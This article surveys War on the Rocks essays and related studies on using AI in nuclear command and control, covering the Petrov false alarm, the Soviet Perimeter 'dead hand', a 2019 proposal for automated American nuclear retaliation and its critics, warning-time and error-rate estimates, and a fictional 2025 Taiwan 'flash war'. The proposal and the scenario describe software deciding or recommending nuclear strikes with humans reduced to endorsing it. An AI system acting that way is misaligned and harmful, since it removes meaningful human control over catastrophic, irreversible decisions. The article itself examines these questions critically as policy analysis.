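# War on the Rocks essays on AI, nuclear command and control, and crisis stability

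## War on the Rocks and how nuclear decisions are made

War on the Rocks is an American online magazine of commentary on war, defence and foreign policy. Since 2019 its contributors have debated how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the risk of nuclear war, and which decisions leading to a launch must stay with people. One contributor proposed software to help officers recognise a false alarm, and two others called for an automated American response to a nuclear attack. The debate concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides on a response and orders the use of nuclear weapons.

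### The magazine

Ryan Evans launched the War on the Rocks site on 8 July 2013. It began as a podcast. Evans (2014), in *War on the Rocks 1st Anniversary Note*, traced it to conversations over whisky in Washington after a spell in Afghanistan, and to frustration with commentary on war that lacked experience and seriousness. At the launch, Evans (2013), in *Introducing War on the Rocks*, promised a "realist" outlook, which starts from states' struggles for power. He also promised contributors with first-hand experience as diplomats, military officers and intelligence professionals, alongside academics who study war. A private company, Metamorphic Media, owns the magazine, according to its *About* page. Its defence technology section, *Cogs of War*, runs in partnership with Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor.

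War on the Rocks publishes edited commentary. Its editors ask for pieces of 800 to 2,500 words with hyperlinks instead of footnotes, according to the magazine's *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting*. They reject about 95 per cent of submissions and often send drafts to a specialist. Although selective, this process is not peer review, in which independent scholars check a study's methods and data before a journal accepts it. An essay of that length can make an argument but has little room for evidence. The editors also reject articles based on survey experiments, so experiments of this kind on how officers or the public respond to AI in a crisis have to be published elsewhere.

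Some contributors, including the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Jacquelyn Schneider, also write for the Texas National Security Review, a peer-reviewed journal founded in 2017. The two publications are easy to confuse because they used to be partners. *Introducing the Texas National Security Review*, published by the University of Texas's Clements Center, credited War on the Rocks with leading the project. In August 2024, *Announcing Sheena Chestnut Greitens as the Editor-in-Chief*, published by the university's Asia Policy Program, still called the journal a joint partnership and named Evans as its publisher. The University of Texas Press took over printing and distribution in January 2025. Later that year, Klein and Maguire (2025) wrote in *The Changing Face of War—And of Our Work* that the two university centres they direct run the journal together, with university funding,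 and did not mention War on the Rocks.

### From a missile launch to a presidential order

In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to a Congressional Research Service primer on launch authority. Generals advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Every earlier step exists to give the president accurate information in time to decide.

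*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) describes a sequence that starts with early warning satellites, which detect a missile within seconds of launch and track it while its engines burn. Once the missile comes over the horizon, forward-based radars track it independently. Under a US rule known as dual phenomenology, two different kinds of sensor must confirm a missile warning, because something that causes a false alarm in one will seldom cause one in the other. For example, reflected sunlight can look like hot exhaust on an infrared sensor, but radar cannot track it.

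Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then weigh the two sets of data against what intelligence agencies know about the world situation, and pass their assessment upwards. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes an escalating series of conference calls. Early calls assess the warning, later ones coordinate a response as the signs of attack grow stronger, and the last ones oversee the sending of orders. The president joins, hears about the apparent attack and the options, and chooses. A military aide who stays nearby carries prepared war plans in a briefcase, the "football". Codes on a card, the "biscuit", prove to the Pentagon that the order comes from the president. Short encrypted messages then go out by several radio and satellite routes, including very-low-frequency signals that reach submarines under water.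 Crews check the message. Two people must act together at each critical step, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile once it has been launched.

All of this has to happen while the attacking missile is in flight. Sankaran puts the flight time at eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. The Congressional Research Service gives around 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the American coast. It also reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and scholar of nuclear command, put the decision time at roughly six minutes in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. An issue brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington, quotes an upper limit of twelve minutes.

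According to the same brief, land-based missiles take two minutes to launch and submarine-based missiles take twelve. If incoming warheads take 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves 28 minutes for detection, confirmation, assessment, briefing and decision before a land-based launch, or 18 minutes before a submarine launch. If the warheads take eight minutes, only six minutes remain before a land-based launch, and a submarine crew could not fire before they landed.

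Submarine crews do not need to launch before an attack lands, because submarines at sea are hard to find. They give the United States much of its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A president who trusts that capability can wait out a doubtful warning. A president who wants to fire land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, an option that NTI calls launch under attack, must decide quickly. So must a president who fears a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. That fear had some basis. Blair (2014) discusses declassified studies, obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser, which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. Surviving submarines would then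 be of little use, because the government could not reach them.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side has a strong reason to strike first. Fear of decapitation weakens it. If one government believes that a quick strike could prevent retaliation, it has a reason to strike first, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to strike even sooner. Time pressure also does harm by leading people to fall back on mental shortcuts, a point that the *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review makes about new military technologies in general.

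American analysts disagree about whether to keep the option of a prompt launch. Critics cite several false warnings during the Cold War and would remove the option so that a president would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders reply that a president can always choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This argument depends on false warnings looking ambiguous, but the Soviet Union had one in 1983 that did not.

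### The Petrov false alarm

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer when the Soviet early warning system indicated that the United States had launched several intercontinental missiles. In remarks that Sankaran quotes, Petrov later said the satellites gave this warning "with the highest degree of certainty". He correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack.

Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, give two reasons why Petrov judged the missile warning false: the number of missiles was suspiciously low, and the early warning radars had not detected them. Sankaran focuses on Petrov's state of mind, including the "funny feeling in my gut" and his wish not to be the person who started a third world war, but also quotes the remark that nobody starts a war with only five missiles.

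These reasons are not equally good. Doubting the warning because the radars detected nothing is an application of dual phenomenology, which a junior clerk could have done with a checklist. The argument from five missiles takes more knowledge. An attacker who strikes first has to destroy the other side's ability to hit back, and five missiles could not do that to an arsenal of thousands. But if a few weapons could decapitate Washington, a few might have been aimed at Moscow for the same purpose, so the inference was not certain. The dread of starting a war is not evidence about whether the satellites were right, and it could lead an officer to dismiss a true warning as easily as a false one.

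Sankaran sees the episode as a case of moral restraint, while Depp and Scharre see it as a case of contextual understanding that automated systems often lack. Both readings fit what Petrov said. How near the world came to war is less clear, because Petrov's job was to report warnings, not to launch weapons, and leaders above him might also have hesitated.

American officers have caught errors too. The *Introduction* retells a story from political scientist Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear got inside the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that a shooting war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

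### What counts as automation

A machine can do a check like Petrov's radar check by following a rule. In rule-based automation, engineers write down in advance what the system will do with each input, and anyone with access can inspect the rule afterwards. Nuclear warning has relied on automation since the 1950s, when the United States built SAGE, a network of computers at 24 command centres that processed radar data on incoming Soviet bombers and directed aircraft and missiles to intercept them. By Sankaran's account, it cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. Hays describes later missile-warning radars that filtered cluttered returns automatically and, by the 1970s, satellites that picked out the infrared signature of a missile plume from the background. Such systems can also fail. In 1979, a training tape at NORAD caused a false warning that reached a threat assessment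 conference but went no further.

In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing rules, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples. In deep learning, the model is a neural network of many layers. People often cannot tell from the finished model what rules it follows. The method works best when examples are plentiful, as with satellite photographs of vehicles or buildings. There are no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack on the United States, so developers may have to fill the gap with synthetic data from simulations and war games. The *Introduction* warns that such data could produce wrong assessments in a crisis.

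A large language model is a machine-learning model trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can summarise intelligence reports, answer questions and recommend a course of action in ordinary prose. It could easily write out Petrov's argument about the five missiles, because the story appears often in its training text. That would be weak evidence that it could judge the next warning, which will differ from Petrov's in ways no one has written about yet.

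Writers in this debate often use "AI" for several different technologies. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) state that various types of AI have long been part of American and Russian NC3. This is true of the tools that were considered advanced AI during the Cold War. But that history gives little reason for confidence in deep learning, which has different weaknesses, and Reiner and Wehsener ask whether anyone could test it well enough.

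Most proposals concern decision-support systems, or software that analyses information or recommends actions to a person who keeps the formal authority to decide. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a requirement that a person take part in a decision before the system acts on it. The United States made this official policy for nuclear use in 2022. The safeguard depends on how independently that person judges the system's output. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than one should, reduces that independence. An officer in Petrov's position with a strong automation bias would have passed the warning on, even though the requirement for a human in the loop would have been met.

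### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also feared decapitation. American presidents had responded to that risk by giving certain generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Blair writes that this was unacceptable in the centralised Soviet system, whose leaders instead dug deep command bunkers and built a dead hand. A dead hand automates some or all of the launch process so that a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons even if its leaders are dead or cannot respond. The Soviet system, Perimeter, entered service within two years of Petrov's false alarm, according to a book extract published by Engadget as *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*.

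Depp and Scharre give the fullest description of Perimeter, which they qualify with "reportedly". While the system is switched on, a network of sensors checks for signs that a nuclear attack has occurred. If the sensors detect them, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none comes, it bypasses the normal chain of command and passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer on duty.

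Other accounts disagree about how much was left to that officer, or to anyone:

| Account | What the machinery did | Did a person still have to launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Depp and Scharre | Detected an attack, waited, transferred launch authority | Yes, a junior duty officer |
| Reiner and Wehsener | Used signal rockets to radio launch messages; gathered changes in Soviet command and control and presented them to a person | Yes, the person in charge of the nuclear button |
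| Blair | "Automated retaliation" | Not stated; the wording suggests not |
| RAND, a research organisation | Allowed launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders | Not stated; the wording leaves room for a duty officer |

The two War on the Rocks essays agree that a person remained in Perimeter's launch process. Reiner and Wehsener insist that people were to be fully involved "no matter what". But they also define a dead hand as a system with authority to make launch decisions while humans stand outside the loop, and the Perimeter they describe does not meet that definition. Blair's passing phrase is too brief to show that the essays are wrong. The safest reading is that Perimeter removed the need for an order from the top at the moment of launch, but probably still required a person to act. What it does today is less certain. Depp and Scharre cite senior Russian officials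 who called it combat ready in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved.

Perimeter had a benefit for crisis stability. A Soviet leader who knew that retaliation was assured had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning and could take longer to think. Depp and Scharre weigh this against the risk that an accident could more easily lead to nuclear war. The officer who makes the final launch decision in their version would also be worse placed than Petrov, who could compare the satellite warnings with radar data and report his doubts to superiors. Perimeter's officer would have launch authority because the superiors had gone silent, and would have trouble telling whether the government had been destroyed or a communications link had failed.

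The United States had a similar set of signal rockets, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. Reiner and Wehsener note that its designers, fearing accidents, never combined it with anything like the dead hand.

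## The 2019 debate over an automated American nuclear response

The debate in War on the Rocks opened in April 2019 with a proposal to use AI to hold back a nuclear response. Sankaran wrote that people who must act on a nuclear warning are stressed both by having too much information and too little time in a chaotic crisis, and by the moral stakes, above all the fear of killing an immense number of people. NORAD's computers already relieve much of the overload by sorting data before it reaches senior officials, and Sankaran expected AI to improve on this only slightly. But the officials then have little left to judge. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces their role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

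Sankaran wanted to address the moral stress with an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack was under way, drawing on more than technical sensor data. If it found such evidence, a frightened official would have grounds to wait. If it found none, leaders could be more confident that they had good reason to respond. Another advantage of this use of AI is that its mistakes would usually do less harm. A president who wrongly dismissed a true warning might lose the land-based missiles but could still retaliate with submarines, whereas believing a false warning might start a nuclear war.

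### Able Archer and the shortage of false alarms

Sankaran gave Petrov and Leonard Perroots as examples of people who resisted a warning in 1983. Perroots, then head of intelligence for US Air Forces in Europe, was on duty during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to Sankaran, Perroots chose not to respond to incoming nuclear alerts, distrusted the data and challenged protocol.

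Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, recalled reading an intelligence report on the morning of 5 November 1983 that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. No sensor had reported a missile. His commander asked whether to raise the alert level of real American forces. Perroots replied that the evidence was insufficient and they would keep watching. A second report, in December, showed that another Soviet air army had at the same time made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots found the two reports together "much more ominous", and was unsure what he would have advised had he known then.

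So Perroots lacked data rather than distrusting it, and software that assembled all the intelligence at once might have pushed him towards the more dangerous choice. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memorandum drew the opposite lesson. They wanted faster and more accurate warning for commanders, because without it another officer might recommend a precautionary alert "that could have serious escalatory consequences". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released their reply along with a presidential advisory board's finding that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

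Historians dispute how dangerous Able Archer was. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found that Soviet and allied observers watched the exercise calmly, and that a Soviet intelligence project to detect preparations for a surprise attack was nowhere near operational. Miles (2021) made the same argument in War on the Rocks, in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. The dispute matters for Sankaran's proposal to train the algorithm on past false alerts and warning failures. Able Archer is a poor training example because the Soviet alert was real and specialists still disagree about the intention behind it.

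There are few clear false alarms, and their causes differ. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. The next month, a training tape caused a false alarm at NORAD. In June 1980 the cause was a faulty minicomputer. Engineers try to fix each fault after it occurs, so the next false alarm will probably have a new cause. Because all these examples are false alarms, an algorithm that labelled every warning false would classify them perfectly but miss any real attack.

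Developers would therefore have to add simulated attacks. In an interview for *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Michael Horowitz warned of the risks of depending on simulated data. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force program that had learned to recognise targets from a sensor viewing a single missile at an oblique angle. Its performance fell sharply when testers gave it data from a sensor viewing several missiles from almost directly above, yet it gave them false confidence in its results.

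The old cases could still help test simple rules. In one of the June 1980 alerts, screens at the Pentagon's command centre showed six incoming missiles while screens at its alternate command centre showed 2,020, according to a declassified account published by the National Security Archive. A program that compared the two displays would have caught the contradiction without machine learning.

### The proposal for an automated response

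Four months after Sankaran's essay on the danger of responding to a false alarm, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, worried that the United States would respond too late to a real attack. Missiles had already cut the warning time for a Soviet attack from hours, when bombers were the threat, to minutes, and the United States had adapted with better sensors and communications. Lowther and McGiffin doubted that it could adapt again, because Russia and China were developing stealthy cruise missiles, as well as hypersonic weapons that fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. An enemy who believed that a president could not detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in time might no longer fear retaliation.

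Lowther and McGiffin weighed three alternatives to automation. First, the United States could build forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles from silos to roads and railways, but it would then have to accept many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of its leadership, before responding. Second, it could improve its intelligence and strike first once it saw an enemy preparing to attack. They called this "antithetical to American values", but possibly better than national destruction. Third, it could place missiles near its rivals' borders and coasts, so that their leaders faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. They admitted that if one rival refused, a race for first-strike dominance would follow. Only the survivable forces would clearly help crisis stability, since the other two policies would give both sides more reason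 to strike first.

Their fourth option was an AI-based NC3 system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. Software would then detect an attack, select the response the president had approved for it and direct the forces to carry it out. Perimeter was meant for the exceptional case in which Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces. The American system, by contrast, "would determine the response based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Field pointed out that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. That would make it more vulnerable than Perimeter to a false warning, because a nuclear explosion on home soil is much harder to mistake than a missile thousands of kilometres away.

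A president who chose responses in advance could think without a deadline, and a human would still have made the decision. But the president would have made it without knowing anything about the particular warning. If satellites showed five missiles and radar showed none, the response would be whatever planners had assigned to five missiles, unless they had foreseen that combination.

Lowther and McGiffin hedged their proposal, writing that the United States "may need" such a system and that AI was "no panacea". In one passage, they thought AI was best suited to assisting people and expected it to ease the time problem only "to a small degree". That passage describes a decision-support system, whereas the rest of the proposal describes a machine that starts a nuclear war on standing orders. They also wrote that which option the country chose was not their primary concern.

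Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Shanahan was otherwise enthusiastic about military AI, but he called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature. A commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, conceded that Lowther and McGiffin might have identified the problem correctly but rejected their solution.

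Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered that critics had attacked a straw man. He wrote that the original essay's title was a provocation and that AI was only one of four possibilities. He also objected that sceptics expect perfection from AI while tolerating stress, bias and groupthink in people. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of security, and that any AI would need the same. His point about human error is fair, but the need for layers of security undercuts the case for automation. Several independent reviews would make the system safer but slower, and its aim was to save time. In March 2024 War on the Rocks published a sequel by the same two authors, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

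### O'Brien's reply

The magazine's fullest rebuttal was *Whither Skynet?*, published in September by O'Brien (2019), a weapons analyst. O'Brien still saw a use for AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Nobody connected the two sets until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing they had evidence of warheads there. Software that linked such records could have warned them.

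O'Brien opposed automated launch, and he argued first that the threat had not changed much. Russia's Avangard is a glide vehicle that is launched on a missile and then manoeuvres as it glides to its target. O'Brien wrote that over a long flight it is slower than an ordinary missile, so leaders would have more warning. Another new Russian weapon, the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, could not reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska. It might destroy a submarine base, but some American submarines are always at sea. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could threaten Washington, as they had for decades. O'Brien thought Russia wanted the new weapons to get past American missile defences and so protect its own ability to retaliate.

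O'Brien argued that even if the threat had grown, the software would have to work with bad information. An enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis. Once fighting begins, sensors and communications links are likely targets. A system that treated lost data as a sign of nuclear attack could launch because of a conventional strike or a broken link. If its designers made it tolerate such losses, it might miss the sudden attack it was supposed to answer.

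O'Brien also objected to a comparison with Go, the board game at which AI had beaten the best human players. Go players can see every stone, and only the opponent's intentions are hidden, but in a nuclear crisis the positions of the pieces are uncertain too. The objection was a little unfair to Lowther and McGiffin, who had raised Go to point out that an AI can learn it through repeated play but cannot learn nuclear war that way. Together, the two differences make success at Go very weak evidence for the proposal.

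He preferred cheaper and better-understood remedies: mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure, and in-flight refuelling for the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay safely in the air for longer. He also suggested a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Like Lowther and McGiffin's system, the letter relies on a decision made in advance, but the submarine's crew can spend days establishing what has happened, and a person has to act on the instructions.

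### How much warning time remains

General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, shared Lowther and McGiffin's view that hypersonic weapons would sharply reduce warning time. In 2019 he told the Senate that such a weapon might arrive in half the roughly 30 minutes that a ballistic missile takes.

The figures given by Fetter and Sankaran contradict both Hyten and O'Brien. Over 6,000 kilometres, a glide vehicle would take 19 minutes and a ballistic warhead on its most energy-efficient path would take 25. Over 8,500 kilometres, the times are 28 and 31 minutes. The glider would arrive three to six minutes sooner, not later as O'Brien claimed. But a country can fire a ballistic missile on a lower, flatter path, and its warhead would then arrive two to four minutes before the glider. American planners have had to consider that possibility for decades. Satellites would still detect the launch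 of the missile carrying the glider, and could track the glider's heat through the atmosphere.

Most of the lost time comes from the rule of dual phenomenology, because gliders fly low and ground radars detect them late. Fetter and Sankaran considered the case most favourable to radar, in which a Russian glider passes almost directly over the American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, on its way to the missile base at Minot, North Dakota. Radar would detect the glider nine minutes later than an ordinary warhead, and the glider would land three minutes earlier. They assumed that the president must give the order at least nine minutes before impact for all the land-based missiles to escape. The president would then have 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary warhead, but only two after it confirmed a glider.

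Two minutes is too short for a considered decision, so this part of Lowther and McGiffin's argument holds. But it applies only to launching land-based missiles under attack, and Russia would need hundreds of long-range gliders to threaten most of the 400 American silos. Automation would not speed up radar detection. The software could wait for the radar and act within two minutes, or act on satellite data alone, the kind of data that nearly misled the Soviet Union in 1983. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might replace the radar confirmation with a second satellite observation, so that one observation detects the launch and the other detects the glider. This would restore some time for a human decision, but both observations would rely on infrared sensors and so be less independent than a satellite and a radar.

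Lowther and McGiffin's most alarming figure, six minutes from launch to impact, came from a RAND engineer speaking about hypersonic cruise missiles. At five times the speed of sound, such a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly close to its target. A short-range attack on Washington is a serious danger, especially if stealth delays detection, but software cannot respond to missiles that no sensor has detected. O'Brien's dispersed command posts would help even without warning.

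Horowitz made the broader argument to Field that a secure second-strike capability makes some loss of warning time tolerable. Lowther and McGiffin objected that retaliating later means letting the first strike land. An automated launch could save American missiles from destruction and perhaps hit enemy weapons not yet fired, but it would not stop the warheads already in flight either. The strongest remaining argument for automation is that it might deter an enemy who expected to cut off the president, but survivable communications offer the same benefit without giving software the power to launch.

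### Counting systems and compounding errors

In November 2019 Reiner and Wehsener complained that the argument over launch decisions was drawing attention away from a more practical one. The United States was about to modernise its whole NC3 system, and deep learning could be built into dozens of components that make no decisions. Published estimates of the number of components ranged from 107 to 240. Reiner and Wehsener identified about 99 from open sources and, after interviewing specialists, judged about 39 per cent of them plausible candidates for deep learning. Their examples included radio receivers, submarine radio rooms and satellite communications.

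They then wrote that "93-plus" systems could use deep learning, which is 39 per cent of the highest estimate, 240. The same percentage of the lowest estimate is about 42. Both figures assume that the components they could not identify, many of them presumably secret, resemble the ones they could. The count left out most space systems, and including them might raise the number. The figure estimates where the technology might fit, and none of the designers they spoke to had mentioned any plan to use deep learning in these systems.

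It led them to ask how errors would add up if many components relied on deep learning and passed information upwards. Nobody has published real error rates, but an example with invented ones shows why they were concerned. Suppose that each of 93 systems has a 0.1 per cent chance of making an error during a crisis, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all 93 work correctly is 0.999 to the power of 93, or about 91 per cent, which leaves about a 9 per cent chance of at least one error. With 42 systems, that chance would be about 4 per cent. With 93 systems and an error rate of 1 per cent each, it would be about 61 per cent.

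Redundancy can stop an error in one part of the network from becoming a false attack warning that everyone believes. If a satellite system and a radar system each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, the chance that both give one is one in a million. But if the same flaw affects both, the chance could be as high as one in a thousand, in which case the second system adds no protection. Two deep-learning models trained on the same simulated attacks could share such a flaw even though one processes infrared data and the other processes radar data. This is why Reiner and Wehsener asked what deep learning would mean for dual phenomenology.

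The June 1980 alerts show both effects. One faulty NORAD minicomputer sent false warnings to several command centres, so an officer who checked with another centre could have mistaken the same error for independent confirmation. Bomber crews were ordered to start their engines, and the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off. But the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, and officials suspended the alert, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The sensor data exposed the error because it had not passed through the faulty minicomputer.

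Reiner returned to the subject six years later in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner 2025), which gives no new count or error rates but describes the AI in these systems. Most of it is narrow, built for a single task, and much of it, including early warning software, follows fixed rules. Planners have preferred software whose reasoning they can predict and verify. The 2019 figure therefore looks more like an upper range for the future than a description of the present.

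Mishra and Reiner praise NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture and lets operators assess threats faster. This matters for independence because one error could spread to everyone who relies on that picture, as the minicomputer's error did, unless operators can still consult the separate sensors.

Mishra and Reiner also expect the technology to shift by about 2030 to groups of AI agents that divide up a task and pass results to one another. Each agent would then rely on results that may contain another's mistakes, so the calculation for independent errors would no longer apply. They list trustworthy reasoning and reliable operation with damaged communications among the unsolved problems. They also quote Strategic Command's 2025 policy, which commits the command to keeping a human in the loop for every step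 critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Read literally, that covers the software that prepares a warning as well as the launch order.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, counts a use of AI as lower-risk if, among other things, a failure would have minimal consequences, people have time to review the output, and operators can isolate the system when it fails. Software that predicts when a radio will need repair can meet all three conditions, but a program that gives every command centre its picture of an incoming attack would be unlikely to meet any of them.

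## Faster crises and the meaning of human control, from 2022 on

The 2019 essays were mostly about the minutes after a missile warning, while Johnson (2022), in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, looked at the hour before one. He expected AI to have little effect on launch decisions, since experts and nuclear-armed states broadly agreed not to delegate them. He worried instead about AI in intelligence, cyber operations and conventional weapons, where it would speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to think.

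### Johnson's flash war

His example is a fictional war over Taiwan in 2025. Both sides have rushed decision-support systems into service without proper testing. The American system, SPRS, supports non-lethal work such as logistics and cyber operations. China fields a similar one, SIAS, because it fears falling behind.

At 06:30 a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks a Chinese robotic vessel that is gathering intelligence in Taiwan's waters. By 06:50 bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations have inflamed the incident so much that Beijing can't contain it. By 07:15 hackers are attacking American and Taiwanese military networks, and Chinese anti-satellite systems are manoeuvring defensively in orbit. China's automated military logistics are starting up, and its mobile nuclear missile launchers are moving.

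At 07:20 SPRS classes all this as a major impending threat and recommends a show of force. Five minutes later the White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the Taiwan Strait. At 07:35 SIAS reports heavier communications traffic between the American command in the Pacific and the Pentagon, as would be expected after such an order. At 07:40 it raises the threat level for an American first strike, and at 07:45 it recommends a limited conventional attack on American forces, including the air base on Guam. Chinese military leaders approve the attack at 07:50. At 07:55 SPRS warns Washington that the attack is coming and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike to make Beijing call it off. Millions die in the exchange that follows. Afterwards the designers cannot explain the recommendations, and nobody has kept logs that would help.

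The first American recommendation comes only 35 minutes before the nuclear one. People approve every use of force. No sensor fails, and both the launcher movements and the rise in communications traffic are real, but the systems misinterpret them. A government may disperse its mobile missiles to protect them from an attack it fears, or because it plans to fire them. SPRS mistakes the precaution for preparation to fire and recommends a bomber flight. SIAS then makes the same mistake about the communications traffic around that flight.

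A story like this can show that a catastrophe is possible even when a rule requires human approval, but not that it is likely, because Johnson chose every response. Nobody in the story calls the other capital or asks why a logistics system is recommending a nuclear strike. The story also doesn't isolate the effect of AI, and Johnson leaves open whether AI caused the war. The CIA officials who looked back at Able Archer feared that a precautionary alert could lead to escalation with no AI on either side. Someone would have to run the same crisis with and without the software to see what difference AI made.

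A more sceptical commentary, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that political leaders are too self-confident to give up a nuclear decision or to follow a machine against their own judgement. Johnson's leaders, who twice approve a recommendation within five minutes, do look too obedient, but they never have to go against their judgement because the software confirms what they already fear. The commentary also supports Johnson on speed, noting that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came up in the first days, and officials had time to discard them.

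Johnson proposes keeping nuclear weapons and their command systems simple, robust and separate from conventional ones, physically and in doctrine. He thinks this would probably rule out systems like SPRS and SIAS. These measures would help most at 07:55, when software that had been following hackers and supply movements moves on to nuclear options, but less at 07:15, because the Americans would still see the launchers leave their bases. Some equipment is also hard to separate. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also served nuclear forces, the side that lost them might see a nuclear threat, even though neither side had put AI into its nuclear command.

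### What the person in the loop has to do

Depp and Scharre thought AI could strengthen deterrence by improving early warning and making second-strike forces more resilient. But they worried that the official safeguard, a human in the loop, left the human's job undefined. Designers often treat the operator as a backup who will step in when the automation fails, but people who have watched a machine work for hours are bad at noticing when it stops working. In 2003, early in the Iraq war, US Army Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were in the loop both times, but they were not effectively in control of the automation because they did not fully understand it.

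American policy requires human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Depp and Scharre ask which actions those are. An officer might examine the underlying data and form a judgement, or might simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president. A person is involved in both cases. Lin describes an extreme case in which the whole chain is automated, from the satellites and radars to a high-confidence recommendation. This complies with the rule because the president still decides, but the president has only the recommendation to go on.

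Even the words on a screen can shift judgement from the person to the machine. Suppose an algorithm detects signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, but if the screen reads "preparing to launch", the software has already drawn a conclusion that depends on the wider situation. SPRS draws a conclusion of this kind at 07:20.

Depp and Scharre also asked whether to extend dual phenomenology to software by using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. As with a satellite and a radar, if each system gave a false alarm once in 1,000 assessments and their errors were independent, both would give one together once in a million assessments. But if only a tenth of each system's false alarms came from a shared cause, such as the same flawed simulation in both sets of training data, that cause alone would set off both systems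 once in 10,000 assessments, a hundred times as often as with independent errors.

Even the better figure, a one-in-a-million chance of a joint false alarm, would mean one about every two years if the systems made a fresh assessment every minute, or 525,600 a year. Requiring two systems to agree also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each independently misses one attack in a hundred, at least one will miss about two in a hundred.

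Training two systems differently does not protect them from error when both receive the same false input. Lin writes that an AI combining all the early warning sensors would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 training tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies all the data that a real attack would. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to catch the error. This is a better argument for keeping a person in the warning process than any general claim about human wisdom, and it implies that the person needs sources of information the software does not control.

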